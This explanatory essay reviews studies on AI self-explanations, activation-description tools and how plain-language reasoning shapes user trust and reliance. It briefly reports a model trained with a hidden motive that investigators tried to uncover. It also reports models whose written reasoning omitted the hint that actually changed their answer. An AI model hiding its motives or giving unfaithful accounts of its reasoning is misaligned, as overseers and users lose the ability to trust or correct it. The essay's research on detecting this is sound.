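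The descriptions do contain information about the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of the couplet and edited the related words to match. They converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then changed its rhyme as they intended about half the time. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B descriptions of its own activations from reading an essay. It usually identified the writer's native language better from these descriptions than from the essay itself.

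Operators mostly need to know what a model will do in a new situation, and the evidence that explanations help with this is weaker. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. After early gains, neither longer training nor their improvements to the tool raised its score on this test. They also cite a study in which the descriptions were no more useful than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. They think the activations may contain little information of this kind.

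Researchers are trying to make the descriptions more accurate. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded their tool for true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This improved accuracy, but the descriptions became vague when they did it throughout training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately, since a description that is good overall can still contain a false statement. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use the model's activations to reconstruct the text it was reading, then have a separate model answer questions about the reconstruction. People can read the reconstruction to see what the answers are based on.

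### Explanations that people can check

One reply to these problems is that an explanation can help without being faithful. Barez and colleagues consider a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, but gives textbook medical reasons for it. A doctor can compare those reasons with the patient's symptoms and test results. If they fit, she has good grounds to accept the diagnosis, even though the model reached it another way.

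The same explanation could mislead her about the next patient. If she concludes that the model follows textbook reasoning, she may trust it with a rare disease that its training data barely covers. So an unfaithful explanation can give her a good reason to trust one answer but not the model in general. Barez and colleagues accept that written reasoning can be useful, but want other evidence that it is faithful before anyone treats it as an account of how a model works.

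The tool's claims about the original text are much easier to check than its claims about the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the tool, notes that anyone with the text can catch a false claim about what it contains, such as the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which the tool invented in one case. To check claims about reasoning, the company's researchers look for themes that recur across descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods.

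This approach helped Fraser-Taliente and colleagues with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language. The researchers followed this lead to the training data, where they found questions translated into English next to answers left in the original language. The descriptions didn't have to be right in every detail, because the researchers could examine the data themselves.

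In a harder test, automated investigators had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Anthropic reports that the investigators succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

Most operators can't inspect training data or activations, but they can change a model's input and see whether the output changes. The car seller could enter an old car with low mileage and see that the estimate stays at $10,000. Someone who suspects that a language model is repeating her own opinion could ask the question again in a new conversation without stating that opinion. She would need to try each version several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If the answer consistently changes when she leaves out her opinion, then her opinion influences the answer, whether or not the model's explanation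 included it.

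## Do people trust language models more when they explain themselves?

A plain-language explanation can make people feel that they understand a language model, even if the explanation doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer. It could therefore raise their trust in a wrong answer as easily as in a right one.

In an early test, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024, *Why Would You Suggest That?*) asked 99 people to imagine they were news reporters choosing a headline with an AI's help. The suggestions came in 11 styles. Some had no explanation, some had one before or after the headline, and some had a deliberately made-up one. When people first judged each suggestion separately, they rated their agreement with "I trust this assistant" close to 4 out of 5 on average, and the style made no significant difference. When they later ranked suggestions side by side, they trusted explained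 headlines more than unexplained ones, and genuine explanations more than false ones.

These results are compatible. If everyone trusted the explained headline slightly more, they might all give both headlines a 4 but still rank the explained one first. The ranking is also weaker evidence because the unexplained headline in that comparison came with a statement that the model had thought carefully about its answer, and some participants said such statements made them trust it less. Since people usually see one answer at a time, the separate ratings are probably closer to ordinary use.

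### Trust in right and wrong answers

If people trust most answers they see alone, it matters whether they trust right answers more than wrong ones. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation written by the model Llama 3.3. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

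In about 65% of cases, people based their trust on the explanation. Their average trust was then 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When people relied on their own knowledge instead, the averages were 5.76 and 4.47, and the wider gap came almost entirely from higher trust in right answers. They also trusted wrong answers about a point less on easy questions than on hard ones. People who already know something about the subject can use that knowledge to tell right answers from wrong ones, but they also need the explanation least.

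This is close to a worst case, because the researchers discarded the explanations that seemed least trustworthy. People could not use the remaining explanations to spot errors, but because every answer came with one, the experiment does not show that the explanations raised trust.

Across the experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each was right. Some experiments varied whether the answer came with a long explanation, a short one, or only a statement of how sure the model was. For GPT-3.5, these were typically 115, 34 and 9 words long.

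People were more confident in answers that came with longer explanations, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, people gave the right one the higher confidence estimate 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement. Guessing would score 50%.

The models' ordinary explanations left out useful information about how confident the models were. Researchers can treat the probability a model assigns to its answer as its confidence. By the same measure, the models' confidence scored between 75% and 78%, while people who read the explanations scored about 59% or 60%.

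An explanation can also make people overestimate how well they understand the model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Lee and See valued process information because it helps operators predict what a machine will do in a new situation, but these explanations improved people's predictions only slightly.

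### Following right and wrong advice

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied reliance more directly. Each of their 308 participants answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Before answering each one, they saw an answer from a supposed AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers with GPT-4o, and showed them with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources.

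| What came with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations led people to follow more of the model's answers, both right and wrong. Sources led them to follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones. People followed wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, which tended to make the wrong answer look more plausible.

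The last column averages the results for right and wrong answers, so it depends on how often Theta was right. If people behaved as they do in the table, they would do better with sources alone than with sources plus an explanation only if the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would get 69% of questions right with sources alone and 74% with both. A persuasive explanation helps more when most of the AI's answers are right, though it still makes each wrong answer harder to reject.

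People might find it easier to judge an answer if they can read the reasoning that newer models write before it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* with five groups of 25 high-school graduates. They gave participants exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry that were too hard for most of them to solve, along with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of which were right. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. The table's figures for how often participants accepted wrong answers are calculated from the study's other results.

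| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Explanation in favour of the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning text accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and only 2 points more of the wrong ones. These results are more favorable to reasoning text than the researchers' conclusion that it persuades people without informing them. But each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives some evidence that the full text made people accept more right answers, but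 too little to rank the other formats.

The summaries matter because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show them to users instead of the full reasoning text, as Palod and colleagues point out. People who saw summaries did only slightly better than those who saw the answer alone. Participants also rated the full text and the summaries as the least helpful formats for understanding how the model had reached its answer, although these two formats came closest to a record of that process.

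*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives one reason why reading a model's reasoning may not help much. It distinguishes the reasoning text from how it is presented to users, and notes that even accurate reasoning can make an error hard to find. For example, few people will notice a wrong step on the ninth page of otherwise correct algebra.

### Which flaws do readers notice?

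Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested which flaws in an AI's reasoning people notice. They showed each of 800 people a picture of a social situation, a short description, and an AI's verdict, with its reasoning, on whether the behaviour was acceptable. To create the flaws, they took sound reasoning and removed a key step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants reported whether they saw an error and then whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

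| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Key step missing | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Trust fell when the reasoning was flawed, as it should, but it fell least when steps were missing. That is a problem because missing steps were also the most common flaw the researchers found in the reasoning of six real models. The models in the hint tests similarly left out the hint that had changed their answer. Readers would probably find that omission even harder to notice, because nothing in the question would show that the hint had mattered.

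Confident wording such as "it is evident that" made people less likely to notice errors but did not change how much they trusted the system, so measuring only trust would have missed the harm.

Park and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.82 between trusting the system and agreeing with its verdict. They think people trust a system mainly because they like its conclusion, regardless of how well it reasons. This may be part of the explanation. But contradictions and invented details lowered both agreement and trust, which would produce some correlation even among people who judged the reasoning on its merits.

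### Asking a language model about another model

A language model can also explain the predictions of a separate model, as in the score narration described earlier. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people to decide whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then saw the prediction of an AI that was right 70% of the time and could change their answer. One group saw no explanations. A second could explore charts and other explanations on a dashboard. A third got the same explanations through a scripted chat, and a fourth could ask GPT-4 questions in their own words.

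| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Average time spent | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 62 min |

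The second and third rows cover only cases in which the person first disagreed with the AI. Every form of explanation made people agree with the AI more, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The GPT-4 group took the longest and was the most likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one. Its members also understood the AI less well than people who used the dashboard or the scripted chat, judging by how well they identified the three features that had influenced it most.

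He and colleagues suggest that the explanations and the fluent conversation both created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. The trust questionnaire results partly fit this idea. People who used the dashboard or scripted chat rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did. They did not rate it as significantly more reliable or report significantly higher general trust in it, though their behaviour changed far more than their stated trust.

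A fifth group used a scripted chat that prompted them to compare their own reasons with the AI's. The script did not significantly improve their trust or reliance compared with the ordinary chat.

### Showing users a plan before the model acts

Lee and See recommended showing operators intermediate results they can understand. For a language model that carries out tasks, its plan is a natural candidate. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent based on GPT-3.5 in six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, repaying a credit card and booking flights. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps, then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

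Neither form of control significantly changed how much people trusted the system on a questionnaire, and neither made their trust more accurate on average. Three of the six tasks had good plans and the other three had flawed ones. The results imply that people who could not edit the plans trusted about 87% of the good ones and the same share of the flawed ones.

One of the flawed plans shows why people missed the problem. The user had asked the agent to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 US dollars. The plan put both transactions in the same step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it left one out. Although the tutorial had explained this rule, the plan still read like a sensible answer to the request.

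The ship's officer could compare the track mode's estimate of the current with the water around the buoys. A participant who read the currency plan could see that it matched the request, but to find the flaw she also had to work out how the agent would turn each step into an action. Showing users an intermediate result in plain language therefore isn't enough if they don't know what a wrong one looks like.

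Giving people control over the agent sometimes improved the outcome. In the trip-planning task, the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request. When people could correct its actions but not its plan, the success rate rose from 6% to 23%. Editing the plans slightly improved the currency plan but made all three good plans worse on average.

The experiment tests what happens when people gain control over a plan. It is not a clean test of transparency because everyone, including people who couldn't edit the plan, judged whether it was trustworthy. It therefore doesn't show whether people would have trusted the agent more or less if it had acted without showing them a plan.

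### Which cues help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Several of these experiments included cues other than explanations that might reveal an error. We can sort these cues by Lee and See's three bases of trust: performance, process and purpose.

| Cue | Basis of trust | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Mostly performance | Followed more right answers and fewer wrong ones |
| Stated uncertainty that matches the model's confidence | Performance | Judged better which answers were right, but did not answer better themselves |
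| Visible contradictions | Process | Followed fewer wrong answers |
| Past accuracy | Performance | Adjusted their general trust, but could not tell which answer was wrong |
| Information about what the model is for | Purpose | Not tested |

In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources helped people check whether an answer was right. They could not show how the model had reached it, because GPT-4o wrote the answers and a different product, Perplexity, supplied the links. Sources might still look like process information because a link suggests where the model got its answer, as one person said in an earlier study by Kim and colleagues.

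Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but ignored them. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference. All the links the researchers examined were real and relevant, but people who don't click couldn't tell if a link was useless or fake.

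Showing sources can lower trust in a language model. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used a system that answers questions about research papers. They trusted the language model less when the system matched each claim in an answer with its evidence than when they used an ordinary interface, though their reliance and confidence did not change significantly. Lower trust is reasonable when readers can see that a claim lacks support. People can still be overconfident when they have evidence. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims with retrieved passages were more confident than people who used a model's explanations, whether their judgments were right or wrong.

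Steyvers and colleagues found that people were least confident in an answer that began "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure", and most confident after "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the cases in which this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were much better at judging which answers were likely to be right.

Participants' own answers did not improve, because most of them didn't know the subject. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Students in the vehicle experiments had a similar problem when labels carried a warning to be careful but didn't show which recommendations were wrong.

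Such a warning is more useful to a user who can get help. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 30 are wrong, and flags 30 of its answers as uncertain. Half of the flagged answers are wrong. If the user sends them to an expert who corrects every mistake, she ends up with 85 right answers. If she instead sends 30 answers chosen at random, she ends up with about 79.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people also followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70% of the time, compared with 83% when it did not). One explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The contradictions arose naturally, in only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, so something else about those three questions may have contributed to the difference.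 Designers can't rely on wrong explanations to contradict themselves, but software could look for contradictions and highlight them.

None of these experiments varied what people knew about the model's purpose. Kim and colleagues told all participants that Theta could answer a wide range of questions. This description is accurate for most language models, but it gives users no reason to doubt an answer on any particular subject. Developers of a tool built for one job could describe its limits more usefully.

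### Past accuracy and well-timed explanations

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) studied how people use the simplest form of performance information, past accuracy, over a series of 30 decisions. Adults with a degree answered school science questions, and medical doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each decision, they first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's recommendation and its confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI.

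The doctors' trust affected whether they accepted the AI's next diagnosis. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower, and rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers drew the AI's confidence at random for each case and set its chance of being right to match, so it was no more likely to be right when the doctors trusted it more, even after several correct diagnoses in a row.

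Srinivasan and Thomason then varied the explanations according to trust. The AI gave reasons for its recommendation when someone's trust was low, and reasons the recommendation might be wrong when trust was high. Across the two tasks, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. They found similar benefits when they replaced the simulated AI with a real language model.

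This design follows Lee and See's advice closely, since it raises trust only when trust is too low. It also fits the promising but uncertain result from Palod and colleagues, whose participants accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. However, a real system would need an estimate of its user's trust. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people how much they trusted the system after every decision. When they tried to infer trust from behaviour alone, their estimates were not accurate enough.

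### Would trained operators respond in the same way?

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public recruited online. They answered unfamiliar questions for a small payment, and a wrong answer cost them at most a small bonus. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their headline task lacked the uncertainty that Lee and See's definition of trust requires.

A trained operator knows more about the task, and in the study by Fan and colleagues, people's trust differed much more between right and wrong answers when they relied on their own knowledge. The explanations also helped the doctors, who are the closest group here to trained operators. But Srinivasan and Thomason had only 20 doctors in each group, and the patients were invented. When the doctors' trust was high, they still accepted about a quarter of the AI's wrong diagnoses.

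The models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are also older and make more mistakes than those now in use, and several of the researchers chose questions so that at least half the answers would be wrong. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, a participant who read eight answers saw four errors. An operator who reads 20 answers a day from a model that is right 99% of the time will see one error every five days on average.

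Operators would usually be right to follow such a model's advice more readily. But they would get little practice at spotting errors, and a more capable model may contradict itself less often when it is wrong, removing one of the few cues that people noticed without help.
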